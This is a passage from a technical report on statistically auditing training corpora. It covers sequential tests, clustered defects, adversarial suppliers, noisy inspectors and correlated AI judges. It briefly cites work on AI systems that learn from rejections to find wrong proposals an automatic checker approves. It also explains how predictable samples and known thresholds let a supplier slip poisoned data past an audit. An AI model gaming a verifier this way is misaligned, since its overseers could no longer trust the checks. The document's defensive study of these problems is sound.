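| 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 16.0% | 23 / 33 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10.3% | 17.8% | 23 / 32 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 12.5% | 19.7% | 23 / 30 |
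| 0.25 | 0 | 15.8% | 24.3% | 21 / 27 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 40.1% | 25.1% | 23 / 23 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62.2% | 19.2% | 18 / 17 |

Correlation within clusters does moderate harm here. Even at a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is only 1.5 because the clusters are so small. With a fixed sample of 67 clusters, missed detections rose by about the same proportion, from 5.4% to 9.7%. Olives and colleagues expect correlations below 0.05 in most malnutrition surveys, partly because field studies in Sudan found values that low. As in the block example, surveys became shorter as the correlation rose.

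Correlation between clusters is much more damaging. If all pairs of children have a correlation of 0.05, the results behave as if the whole surveyed area shared a rate that varies around 10% with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Sampling more clusters from the same area doesn't average out this variation, and the fixed sample missed 39% of bad areas too. Olives and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume no correlation between clusters if surveyors choose the clusters at random. An auditor who reads only the beginning of a corpus can't rely on that assumption, because the selection isn't random.

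Entomologists have long used the SPRT on counts of insects that gather on some plants and avoid others. They usually treat each plant as one observation and model the counts with a negative binomial distribution, whose variance can be much larger than its mean. *Sequential testing of complementary hypotheses about population density* (Rincon, McCabe and Crowder, 2025) describes such a test for tomato leafminers, comparing a mean of 8 larvae per plant with a mean of 10. The test allows for clumping on each plant but still treats the plants as independent of one another.

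The test also needs a value for the degree of clumping. In simulations of forest tent caterpillars, the entomologist Nyrop found that the SPRT tolerated changes in this value, but warned that this isn't true everywhere. A rival method, Iwao's sequential decision rule, did worse. Nyrop and Simmons (1984), in *Errors Incurred When Using Iwao's Sequential Decision Rule in Insect Sampling*, report that its actual error rates were much larger than the stated ones. One of their three reasons is that the rule wrongly uses an ordinary confidence interval to decide when to stop, so clumping doesn't explain all of the excess error.

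Neighbouring plants may also resemble each other. Li, Jeske and colleagues, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Spatially Correlated Count Data*, counted mites in two blocks of avocado trees in California. They estimated a correlation of 0.23 between adjacent trees in one block and none in the other. They propose using a first visit to estimate how far the correlation reaches, and then sampling only trees farther apart than that. In their simulations, error rates were between 6% and 12%, against a target of 10%. The simulated trees were independent, however, so these results don't show whether the spacing removes the correlation.

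DePalma, Jeske and colleagues (2012), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing With Spatially Correlated Presence-Absence Data*, avoid the preliminary sample by always choosing the tree farthest from those already sampled. They also model the similarity of leaves on the same tree. Distance predicts correlation less reliably in a training corpus, where copies of one bad page may be millions of items apart.

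### Fewer files or fewer items

The simplest remedy is to draw single items at random, which requires no estimate of the correlation and keeps the number of checks low. Collecting the items can be slow, however, because 225 random items may come from 225 different files.

If opening a file takes a lot of work and checking an item takes little, drawing a few clusters can be better. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, work out the costs for a case much like annotation. In Rwanda, community health workers record data on the households they visit, including the number of young children, and some workers make more mistakes than others. A supervisor wants to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 25%, with at most a 10% chance of mistaking either for the other. The sample size is fixed in advance.

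With an intracluster correlation of 0.1, these plans meet the targets:

| Workers drawn | Households per worker | Households in total | Cost at $500 per worker and $10 per household | Cost at $300 per worker and $50 per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | $10,200 | $7,000 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | $4,770 | $4,050 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | $2,360 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | $1,950 | $3,150 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | $2,360 | $7,400 |

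Using three or four workers is cheapest, although it roughly doubles the number of households. With two workers, the saving in visits no longer outweighs the extra checks, and each worker has only 40 to 60 households anyway.

The audit also needs a minimum number of clusters, because k clusters are never worth more than about k/ρ independent items, however many items the auditor checks in each. If an audit needs 20 independent items and ρ is 0.2, three clusters can't be enough. In simulations, error rates often exceeded their limits when the true correlation was higher than the plans assumed, and the plan with four workers was more vulnerable than the one with nine.

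### Clusters in a sequential test

An auditor can build the correlation into an SPRT by treating each cluster as one observation. The beta-binomial distribution is a common choice for yes-or-no results. It assumes that each cluster has its own defect rate, which varies around p according to ρ. *Sequential testing of hypotheses about population density with the sequential.pops package*, a guide to software for insect surveys, uses it for clustered data. Madden and Hughes (1999), writing about plant diseases, point out that cluster samples are needed to tell whether this distribution or the ordinary binomial fits.

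The model greatly reduces the weight of repeated defects within a block. With blocks of ten items, rates of 1% and 3%, and ρ = 0.1, a block with one defect multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.6, and a block with ten defects multiplies it by 4.8. If the auditor wrongly assumed independence, ten defects would multiply it by 59,049. Clean blocks also count for less, so acceptance without any defects takes 16 blocks instead of 12.

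The guarantee also fails if ρ is wrong. Suppose each block is actually either all bad or all clean. The auditor still accepts after 16 clean blocks, which happens in 61% of audits when the defect rate is 3%.

Betting on cluster averages avoids this problem. The auditor draws a cluster at random, checks all its items or a random few, and records the defective share Y. If the clusters are the same size, the expected value of Y is p, however strongly the items are correlated. If they differ in size, the auditor can draw them with probability proportional to size. For each candidate rate c, the auditor multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Y − c), as in ATLAS, with the stake λ fixed before the draw. In a small corpus, the auditor must adjust c after each cluster, as with single items. The auditor updates the capital only after finishing the checks on a cluster, so they cannot stop partway through one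 because it looks bad.

This protection requires many clusters. Even with the largest possible stake, ruling out a rate of 3% at the 5% level takes 99 clean clusters in a row, or 990 checks at ten items per cluster. Checking one random item from each of the 99 clusters would give the same result, because the method must remain valid when all the items in a cluster are alike. The other nine items help only when clusters contain a mixture of good and bad items. They then make Y less variable, so the auditor can use larger stakes.

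### Models for consecutive items

An auditor who must read items in order can instead model the results as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next result depends only on the current one. If the overall defect rate is p and neighbouring results have correlation r, the next item is defective with probability p + r(1 − p) after a defect and p(1 − r) after a clean item.

Suppose r is 0.9, so that defects come in runs of about ten. The first defect of a run still triples the likelihood ratio, because its probability is 0.3% at the unacceptable rate and 0.1% at the acceptable one. The probability that the next item is also defective is 90.3% and 90.1%, respectively, so a second defect multiplies the ratio by only 1.002. A clean item that follows another clean one lowers the score by 0.0020, compared with 0.0204 for independent draws. Accepting a corpus without any defects therefore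 takes 1,115 items, ten times as many as with independent draws.

If the model is correct, Wald's error bounds hold because the conditional probabilities in the ratio are the true ones. Grossi and Lops (2008), in *Sequential detection of Markov targets with trajectory estimation*, studied such a test for radar, where the signal comes from a moving target that follows a Markov chain. They note that the error bounds hold under very general conditions, but that when observations are dependent, the test is generally no longer guaranteed to stop, to have a finite average length or to be optimal. They prove that the first two guarantees hold under certain conditions, including that the chain settles into a steady pattern. The test is optimal only in the limit, as both error probabilities approach zero.

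Gyori and Paulin (2014), in *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, need to know less about the chain. Their error bounds use only its spectral gap γ, a number that measures how quickly the chain forgets its current state. For the two-state chain above it is 1 − r, or 0.1. To tell whether the rate is above or below a threshold by at least δ, with an error probability of at most ε, their fixed-size test takes

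$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma\,\delta^2}$$

items. For 1% against 3%, δ is one percentage point. With ε = 5%, the test takes about 30,000 items even if they are independent, and 300,000 if r is 0.9. Their sequential test would still need roughly 130,000 on average for a corpus with 1% defects. The bound is expensive because, like Hoeffding's, it doesn't use the fact that rare defects have a low variance. Gyori and Paulin designed it for computer simulations, which can produce another observation cheaply. They also usually have to estimate the gap from the data, and an overestimate would make the test stop too early.

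An asymptotic confidence sequence is less demanding, but its coverage only approaches the stated level as the sample grows. For dependent data, the auditor estimates the long-run variance, which includes the covariances between neighbouring items. In the Markov example this is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

or 19 times the variance for independent items. An interval of the same width therefore needs about 19 times as many items. The approximation works only if the correlation fades with distance and the sample contains many separate runs of defects. An auditor who has seen nothing but clean items would estimate a variance of zero, and the interval would shrink to a single point at 0%. In the block example with a 1% defect rate, the first 12 blocks are all clean in 89% of audits, and it takes about 1,000 blocks, or 10,000 items, to find ten bad ones.

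## Do the guarantees hold when an adversary chooses the data?

Careless annotators and bad websites cluster their defects by accident, but an adversary can place defects with the auditor's test in mind. Whether this defeats the test depends mostly on whether the adversary or the auditor chooses first. The test's stated error rates hold if the adversary must fix the whole corpus before the auditor makes an unpredictable random draw, but they are not guaranteed at all if the adversary can predict the draw. Other cases lie in between, such as a supplier who delivers items one by one and sees which ones the auditor picks.

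### When the corpus comes first

Suppose a supplier knows everything about the audit that tests a 1% defect rate against 3%, including its thresholds and software, except the random numbers used for shuffling. The supplier can put 30,000 defects anywhere in a corpus of a million items. The auditor then shuffles the items and checks them in the shuffled order. As with accidental clusters, only the number of defects affects the chance of detection, so the probability of missing them is still about 10%.

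The guarantee holds for each fixed corpus, so it holds for whichever corpus the supplier picks. The same is true of ATLAS. An attacker who knows its prediction model can hide defects where the predicted defect rate is low, but this only makes the audit longer, as the deliberately spoiled predictions did.

Much poisoning happens before the auditor samples the data. For example, someone who plants web pages for a crawler to collect must do so before an auditor can sample the finished crawl. But the guarantee covers only the defect rate, and an attack may need far fewer poisoned items than an acceptable rate allows.

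A supplier who takes part in the audit may want to change the corpus late, so both sides need a procedure that fixes the order of moves:

1. The supplier numbers the items and publishes a cryptographic hash of the list. This is a short string that changes if anyone alters, adds or moves an item.
2. Both sides write down the definition of a defect, the test, its thresholds, and the program that turns a seed (the starting number of a random-number generator) into an order of items.
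3. Only then do they create the seed, for example by rolling dice in public.
4. The auditor checks the items in the resulting order.

The seed can be public because the corpus can no longer change. Anyone can then work out which items the auditor should have checked. A public seed also protects the supplier, since an auditor who chose the seed in private could try several and keep one that led to the desired verdict.

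A seed of 42 offers no protection, because many programmers use it out of habit and the supplier could guess it. Computing the seed from the hash of the corpus is also a mistake, because the supplier could swap two items to get a new hash, simulate the audit's draw, and repeat until the corpus passes. At a defect rate of 3%, this takes ten attempts on average. Even at 10%, about one order in 115,000 passes, and a computer can easily try that many.

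The hash must cover the content of the items. A corpus of web addresses isn't frozen, because the owner of a page can change its content after the audit. If the supplier can't produce an item that the auditor has drawn, the item should count as a defect. Otherwise the supplier could hide defective items by claiming to have lost them.

### Predictable samples

An auditor who reads the corpus in file order accepts it after 111 clean items. A supplier who knows this can put 111 clean items at the front and make the other 999,889 defective. The probability of a missed detection is then 100% instead of 10%. Stricter thresholds don't help, because the supplier only has to add a few more clean items.

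A single random choice is not enough either. Suppose the auditor picks a random starting point among the first 1,000 items and then checks every thousandth item. Each item has the same chance of selection, so the sample's defect rate is right on average. But the supplier can arrange the corpus so that 30 of the 1,000 starting points select only defective items and the other 970 select only clean ones. The corpus then has a 3% defect rate and passes 97% of the time. If half of the corpus is defective, it can pass half the time. One random number determines the whole sample, so the sampled items behave like a single large cluster.

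### Adversaries who watch the sample

Some corpora arrive as a stream. A contractor may deliver new items every day and get back the ones that failed inspection, which reveals something about what the auditor sampled. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) models such a situation as a game. In each round, the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the updated sample before choosing the next item. The adversary has unlimited computing power and wants the final sample to misrepresent the stream.

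They study Bernoulli sampling, which keeps each item with the same probability, and reservoir sampling, which holds exactly k items. Reservoir sampling keeps the first k items, then takes the i-th item with probability k/i. Each time it takes a new item, it discards a random one of those it already holds.

The attack works on any property that orders the items, such as a score between 0 and 1. The adversary first submits an item with a score of 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range and submits 0.75. Otherwise, it moves to the lower half and submits 0.25. Each later item's score is the midpoint of the remaining range. Every item the sampler keeps therefore scores below all later ones, and every item it passes over scores above them. As a result, a Bernoulli sample consists of the lowest-scoring items in the stream. If the sampler kept 10% of the items,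 the median score in the sample is at about the 5th percentile of the stream.

Reservoir sampling does little better. With a reservoir of 1,000 and a stream of a million items, about 7,900 items enter the reservoir at some point. These are the lowest-scoring items in the stream, and all 1,000 items in the final sample come from them.

Halving the range a million times takes scores with a million binary digits, so Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call this version of the attack "theoretical only". They also give a version that divides the range unevenly and needs fewer digits. By their inequality, about 120,000 are enough against a Bernoulli sample of about 1,000 items from a million. That is 15 kilobytes, which is far longer than any quality score but no longer than a long article. An adversary who writes articles could in principle use their alphabetical order as the score, but the sample would then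 be badly wrong only about alphabetical order, which hardly matters to an auditor.

The share of defects in the sample would still be about right. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that for any one subset of items, fixed in advance, the share in the reservoir is within ε of the share in the stream with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, if

$$k\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

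For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, this gives a reservoir of 73,778 items, however long the stream is. Hoeffding's bound for a random sample from a fixed corpus gives 18,444, a quarter as many. Both figures are large because neither bound uses the low variance of rare defects.

The proof is easiest to follow for Bernoulli sampling, where the sampler keeps each of the stream's n items with probability π. Let D be the number of defects kept so far divided by nπ, minus the number submitted so far divided by n. A clean item leaves D unchanged. A defect raises it by 1/(nπ) − 1/n with probability π and otherwise lowers it by 1/n, so the average change is zero. The adversary decides when to submit a defect but can't influence whether the sampler will keep it, so D is a martingale, though not a test martingale, since it starts at zero and can be negative. Because its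 steps are so small, D is unlikely to end far from zero. The usual proof for a fixed corpus doesn't work here because it assumes the number of defects is settled before sampling starts.

### Why many claims cost more

The bound for one subset works only if the auditor defines a defect before the stream begins. To make claims about several subsets at once, the auditor has to divide the permitted error probability among them. For a family of |R| subsets, the sufficient reservoir size becomes

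$$k\ge\frac{2\left(\ln|R|+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The table gives the result for the same error and confidence as before.

| Subsets the auditor wants to measure | Sufficient reservoir size |
|---|---|
| One definition of a defect | 73,778 |
| 1,000 subsets, such as the defects in each of 1,000 categories | 211,933 |
| A million subsets | 350,088 |
| All items below a threshold, for every threshold on a 32-bit score | 517,392 |

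The last row applies to an auditor who looks at the sample before deciding which scores count as defective. In a fixed corpus, choosing the threshold this late doesn't require a larger sample, since 18,444 random draws with replacement are enough for all thresholds at once. But the repeated-halving attack makes the sample give the wrong defect rate at thresholds chosen this way.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives a tighter bound on the required sample size by replacing ln|R| with the Littlestone dimension, a quantity from online learning theory. It is defined by a game in which a learner knows the family of subsets but not which one the adversary has in mind, and must guess for one item after another whether it belongs to that subset. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary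 can force even the best deterministic learner to make.

For defects in 1,000 separate categories, the Littlestone dimension is 1, because the learner can keep guessing "no" until its first mistake reveals the category. Testing claims about all the categories therefore takes hardly more samples than testing a claim about one, apart from a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. For thresholds on a 32-bit score, the dimension is 32, because the adversary can force a mistake each time the range of possible thresholds is halved. If the score has unlimited precision, the dimension is infinite, and no fixed sample size is enough for streams of every length.

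Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, survey this field and repeat the analysis of sampling. They point out that the game gives the adversary full access to the sampler's internal state, which they call a white-box model. Many adversaries know less. They also stress that feedback can do damage even when nobody intends harm. For example, a contractor who rewrites the annotation guidelines after every batch of returned errors also makes later items depend on the sample.

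The simplest defence is to hide the sample until the stream has ended. The adversary then has no feedback, and Alon and colleagues call such an adversary oblivious. The ordinary guarantees apply because the stream can be treated as fixed in advance. An auditor who can store the whole stream can also freeze it at the end and then draw the sample.

Stopping early is risky in a stream even if the sample is secret. An auditor who accepts halfway through has no evidence about the second half, and the supplier can send clean items until the auditor accepts and poisoned ones afterward. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a somewhat larger reservoir represents, at every moment, the part of the stream that has already arrived. An early acceptance should therefore cover only those items.

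### An adversary who sets the odds

In another kind of model, the adversary controls the probability of a defect but not the result. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) assign a set of probability distributions to each of two hypotheses. Before every observation, the adversary sees all earlier results and picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The observation is then drawn at random from that distribution. The sets must be closed, convex and disjoint, and a result that is possible under one distribution must be possible under all of them.

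Their test depends on which distributions in the two sets are hardest to tell apart. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for yes-or-no checks with rates p and q is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence from p to q is the average evidence for p against q that one check provides if p is the true rate. It generally differs from the divergence from q to p, so the nearest pair can be different in each direction. The modified SPRT keeps a separate log-likelihood score for each pair, one measuring evidence for the first hypothesis and the other for the second, and stops when either score reaches its limit.

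Modak and colleagues prove that the error probabilities stay within their limits whatever strategy the adversary uses. They use the standard argument that the likelihood ratio for the nearest pair of distributions is not expected to grow under the wrong hypothesis, whichever distribution the adversary picks. They also show that, as the permitted error gets smaller, no strategy can delay the verdict much longer than always using the distribution nearest to the other set.

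For a defect rate, one set contains the rates up to p0 and the other the rates from p1 up. The divergence shrinks as two rates approach each other, so p0 and p1 are the nearest pair in both directions. The two scores therefore differ only in sign, and the modified test is Wald's SPRT with the strict thresholds 1/alpha and beta. For 1% and 3%, the divergences are 0.00922 and 0.01316, which are the average changes in Wald's score at those two rates. The theorem excludes rates of exactly 0 and 100%, at which one of the two results is impossible, but the earlier argument from the conditional defect rate covers them.

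The adversary has to obey the limits in every round. If the corpus counts as unacceptable, every item must have at least a 3% probability of being defective, given everything before it. A supplier who puts 111 clean items at the front violates this from the first item, so the theorem doesn't protect an auditor who reads in file order. The model better suits a supplier who controls a process, such as a manager who assigns each item to one of several annotators, all with error rates of at least 3%, without knowing which items they will get wrong.

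In *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022), the adversary instead tries to make the test take longer by distorting the observations, always in the same way and within a distance that the tester knows. If the distortion can move the apparent defect rate by half a percentage point, an auditor who wants to tell 1% from 3% must be able to tell 1.5% from 2.5%, which takes four to five times as many checks.

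### Gaming the thresholds

A supplier can also exploit the test without breaking any rule. By Wald's approximation, a corpus with a defect rate just under 3% has little more than a 10% chance of passing, but the chance rises to 22% at 2.5% and 45% at 2%. If cleaning the data is expensive, the supplier may prefer to risk rejection. A buyer who can't accept a 2.5% defect rate should set p1 at 2.5% or lower.

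A supplier can also lower the defect rate by padding the corpus. A million items with 40,000 defects have a rate of 4%. If the supplier adds a million easy items without defects, the rate falls to 2%, but the buyer still gets 40,000 defects. The contract should therefore specify what the corpus must contain, and the buyer can test the important categories separately.

The test also affects who submits a corpus. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a supplier who has private beliefs about a product and considers the approval threshold before deciding whether to submit it. They checked their model against public data on drug approvals. In a data audit, suppose acceptance is worth $100,000 to the supplier and a submission costs $5,000. A corpus with 3% defects passes one time in ten, so submitting it earns $5,000 on average. If a submission cost more than $10,000,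 submitting that corpus would lose money on average, but a supplier with a good corpus, which passes at least 95% of the time, would still submit it.

### Trying again after a rejection

A supplier whose corpus fails may simply submit it again. Each new audit uses fresh random draws, so a corpus with 3% defects has a new 10% chance every time. After seven independent attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is

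$$1-0.9^7=52\%$$

At a defect rate of 2%, four attempts are enough for a 91% chance.

If a corpus of a million items fails an audit after three defects in 22 checks, correcting only those three barely changes its defect rate. The buyer should treat the corrected corpus as a resubmission, not as a new corpus. A supplier who withdraws a corpus while an audit is going badly has also used up an attempt.

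One remedy is to limit the total probability of a missed detection across all submissions. If the limit is 10%, the auditor can allow 5% for the first submission, 2.5% for the second, 1.25% for the third and so on, so the sum never exceeds 10% however often the supplier tries. This holds even if the supplier changes the corpus in response to each rejection, because every audit uses new random numbers and its bound holds regardless of what happened before.

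| Submission | Chance that a 3% corpus has passed by now, with beta at 10% each time | Beta with the error budget | Clean items needed to accept with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 147 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.5% | 181 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.25% | 215 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.08% | 351 |

The last column uses Wald's strict thresholds, under which a single audit at a beta of 10% would need 113 clean items. The budget therefore makes audits longer for honest suppliers too, but each further attempt adds only about 34 clean items to the minimum.

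Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, use the same idea for AI systems that propose solutions until an automatic check approves one. A system that learns from its rejections can find wrong proposals that pass the check, so false acceptances accumulate. Their method divides the permitted error among the rounds and requires stronger evidence in each. The guarantee holds for any dependence between one proposal and the next.

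A fixed budget can be too conservative, so Hegazy and colleagues also adjust it using labelled records of past runs. This adjustment assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A supplier who changes tactics would violate that assumption, so a fixed budget is safer when buying data.

Industry has cruder rules. Under *MIL-PRF-19500P*, a US military specification for semiconductors, a supplier may resubmit a lot only once after it fails certain tests. The supplier must first show that rescreening can remove the cause of the failure, and then rescreen the entire lot. The new sample must be twice as large and contain no failures. If a random sample of n items from a bad lot has a 10% chance of containing no defects, a sample of 2n items has only a 1% chance.

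None of these rules works if the supplier can disguise a resubmission. After a rejection, the supplier can split the corpus into 100 parts and submit each under a new name. If 3% of the items are defective, about ten of the parts will pass. The buyer can check for this by comparing hashes of individual items with those from earlier submissions, but an exact comparison will miss slightly altered copies.

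### Continuing deliveries

Factories that buy from the same supplier for years have relied more on pressuring the supplier than on the result of any single inspection. ISO (1999) designed its lot-by-lot inspection plans to induce suppliers to maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". The plans also cover data and records. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) replaced that edition in January 2026 and, according to Quality Magazine, still manages risk with switching rules.

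SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* lists the conditions for changing how strict inspection is. Inspection becomes stricter if the inspector rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive batches. It returns to normal after the inspector accepts five batches in a row, and stops if the inspector rejects five while the stricter rules apply. A supplier with a good record qualifies for reduced inspection, which ends when the inspector rejects a batch.

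These rules suit a supplier whose quality changes slowly. *MIL-STD-105E*, an American military standard of the same type, bases its sampling on batches from a stable environment. A strategic supplier could violate this condition by delivering good batches until inspection is at its lightest and then sending a bad one.

An SPRT that never stopped to accept would have a similar weakness. Suppose the auditor keeps adding to one score across all deliveries. After 10,000 checks at a defect rate of 0.5%, the score is about −148. If the rate then rises to 3%, the score takes about 11,000 more checks to return to zero.

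The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$C_n=\max(0,\;C_{n-1}+x_n)$$

Here x is the usual change in Wald's score, +1.099 for a defect and −0.0204 for a clean item. The auditor raises an alarm when C reaches a limit h. A supplier can no longer use clean deliveries to offset defects in later ones.

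Because the monitoring never ends, a false alarm is certain eventually, and CUSUM has no fixed false alarm probability. Page instead used the average number of items until an alarm. If the conditional defect rate never exceeds 1%, this average is at least e^h, which is about 10,000 items for h = 9.21. If the rate then rises to 3% or more and stays there, the alarm comes after at most about 783 further items on average, however clean the earlier deliveries were. For an auditor who checks 50 random items from each large delivery, these averages correspond to at most one false alarm per 200 deliveries and a delay of at most about 16 deliveries.

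*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions the e-detector, which uses e-values to detect a change rather than test a fixed hypothesis.

CUSUM still depends on unpredictable draws. A supplier who knew which items the auditor would check could put one defect after every 54 clean items in that sample and never cause an alarm, whatever the defect rate among the unchecked items.

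## What if the inspection itself is wrong or can be fooled?

An unpredictable draw prevents a supplier from choosing which items the auditor sees, but it doesn't help if the inspector misjudges them. Wald's test, confidence sequences and CUSUM all work on the inspector's verdicts, so their guarantees apply to the share of items the inspector declares defective, which can differ greatly from the share that really are. ATLAS has the same limit, because Lin and colleagues treat the experts' corrections as the truth.

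### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity (Se) is another name for recall, the share of defective items that the inspector flags. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that the inspector passes a clean one. The observed rate is the share of items flagged, which includes both real defects and clean items flagged by mistake:

$$p_{\text{obs}}=Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 items has a defect rate of 0.5%, and the inspector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The inspector flags 400 of the 500 defects, but also 995 of the 99,500 clean items. The observed rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true one, and 71% of the flagged items are clean.

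Wald's test of 1% against 3% should almost always accept this corpus. By Wald's approximation, it rejects the corpus 0.3% of the time with a perfect inspector but about 19% of the time with this one. This inspector wrongly flags some clean items, so even a defect-free corpus would have an observed defect rate of 1%. An inspector who never flags a clean item but misses a fifth of the defects causes the opposite error. A corpus with 3% defects then appears to have 2.4%, and passes 26% of the time instead of 10%.

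Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly defective, depends on the defect rate as well as on the inspector. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula:

$$\frac{Se\cdot p}{Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

For the same inspector, the share of flagged items that are actually defective is 29% at a defect rate of 0.5% and 90% at a rate of 10%. Mendu and colleagues measured 87% for GPT-4o on their labelled pages, so an auditor can't apply that figure to a corpus where toxic pages are much rarer.

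### Correcting the observed rate

If the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity, the equation for the observed rate can be solved for the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example, this is (1.395% − 1%)/0.79, or 0.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to AI judges, which are language models that grade or label items.

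*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the inspector is equally likely to flag a defective item and a clean one. The formula is unstable when the sum is just above 1. If the sum is 1.1, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 1 percentage point in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the sum is near 1.

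In a sequential test, the auditor can correct the two rates being tested instead of the estimate. With this inspector, true rates of 1% and 3% produce observed rates of 1.79% and 3.37%, so the auditor runs Wald's test on the observed rates. The test needs more items because these rates are closer together in relative terms. By Wald's approximation, the average number of items inspected rises from 216 to about 430 when the true rate is 1%, and from 181 to about 420 when it is 3%.

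### When the error rates are uncertain

In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which consists of items whose true status is known. An interval for the defect rate must allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. One way is to combine three intervals. Let f be the share of clean items that the inspector flags, or 1 − Sp. The highest and lowest defect rates compatible with all three intervals are

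$$p_{\max}=\frac{p_{\text{obs,max}}-f_{\min}}{Se_{\min}-f_{\min}}\qquad p_{\min}=\frac{p_{\text{obs,min}}-f_{\max}}{Se_{\max}-f_{\max}}$$

with any negative value replaced by zero. The auditor uses a 97% confidence sequence for the observed rate and a 99% interval for each of the other two. The chances of error add up to at most 5%, so the combined interval is valid at the 95% level whenever inspection stops. The calibration set must have a size fixed in advance, or the auditor needs confidence sequences for the inspector's error rates too.

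Suppose the inspector flagged 160 of 200 known defects and 10 of 1,000 known clean items. The 99% intervals run from 72% to 87% for sensitivity and from 0.37% to 2.1% for the false-positive rate f. Even if the auditor has the whole corpus inspected and 1.395% of items are flagged, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 0, with every flagged item clean, to 1.4%. The auditor can narrow this range with a larger calibration set, but not by inspecting more items.

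Published methods for AI judges mostly assume a fixed sample size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the calibration error, and a way to choose calibration items that shortens the interval. Correcting for a judge's errors can change a result substantially. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two versions of an experiment, and the correction reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. That calculation treated the scorer's sensitivity as uncertain even where it had missed nothing in the calibration set, because a perfect record on a few items doesn't prove perfect sensitivity.

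The calibration items must also resemble the corpus. An auditor who has a more reliable inspector can avoid this assumption by having that inspector recheck a random part of the sample and using the first inspector's verdicts only as predictions, as Csillag and colleagues do.

### Checking a classifier for harmful text

For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wanted to add comments about values to harmful documents in a real training corpus before training a model on them. To find those documents, they used a classifier that scores each text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). It gave 4.7% of the documents in the corpus a score of 3 or more, and 1.0% a score of 5.

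They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a sample. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Claude gave 2.7% the same rating and considered 61% benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. The classifier rated 1% of the corpus severe, but if Claude's scores are right, the documents that deserved that rating make up only about 0.03% of the corpus. No people checked this sample, so these figures only measure agreement between two models.

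The check shows little about what the classifier missed. Both samples came from documents that scored at least 3, and Minder and colleagues note that they did not measure misses below that score. Documents scoring below 3 make up 95.3% of the corpus. If one in a thousand of them were severe, the classifier would have found at most 22% of all severe documents. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 3,000 random documents from this group and find no severe ones.

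Minder and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold. The low precision mattered little to them, because a false positive only added a comment to a harmless text. An auditor who wants to know the rate of severe documents would find the same classifier almost useless without a second inspection.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of defects independently, all three miss a given defect only 0.8% of the time. But reviewers often make the same mistakes. Ten non-experts might well agree on the wrong label for the sidewinder in ImageNet.

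Several studies have measured this for AI judges. They use the same calculation as the design effect for clustered items. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

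Using different models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still did better than any single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

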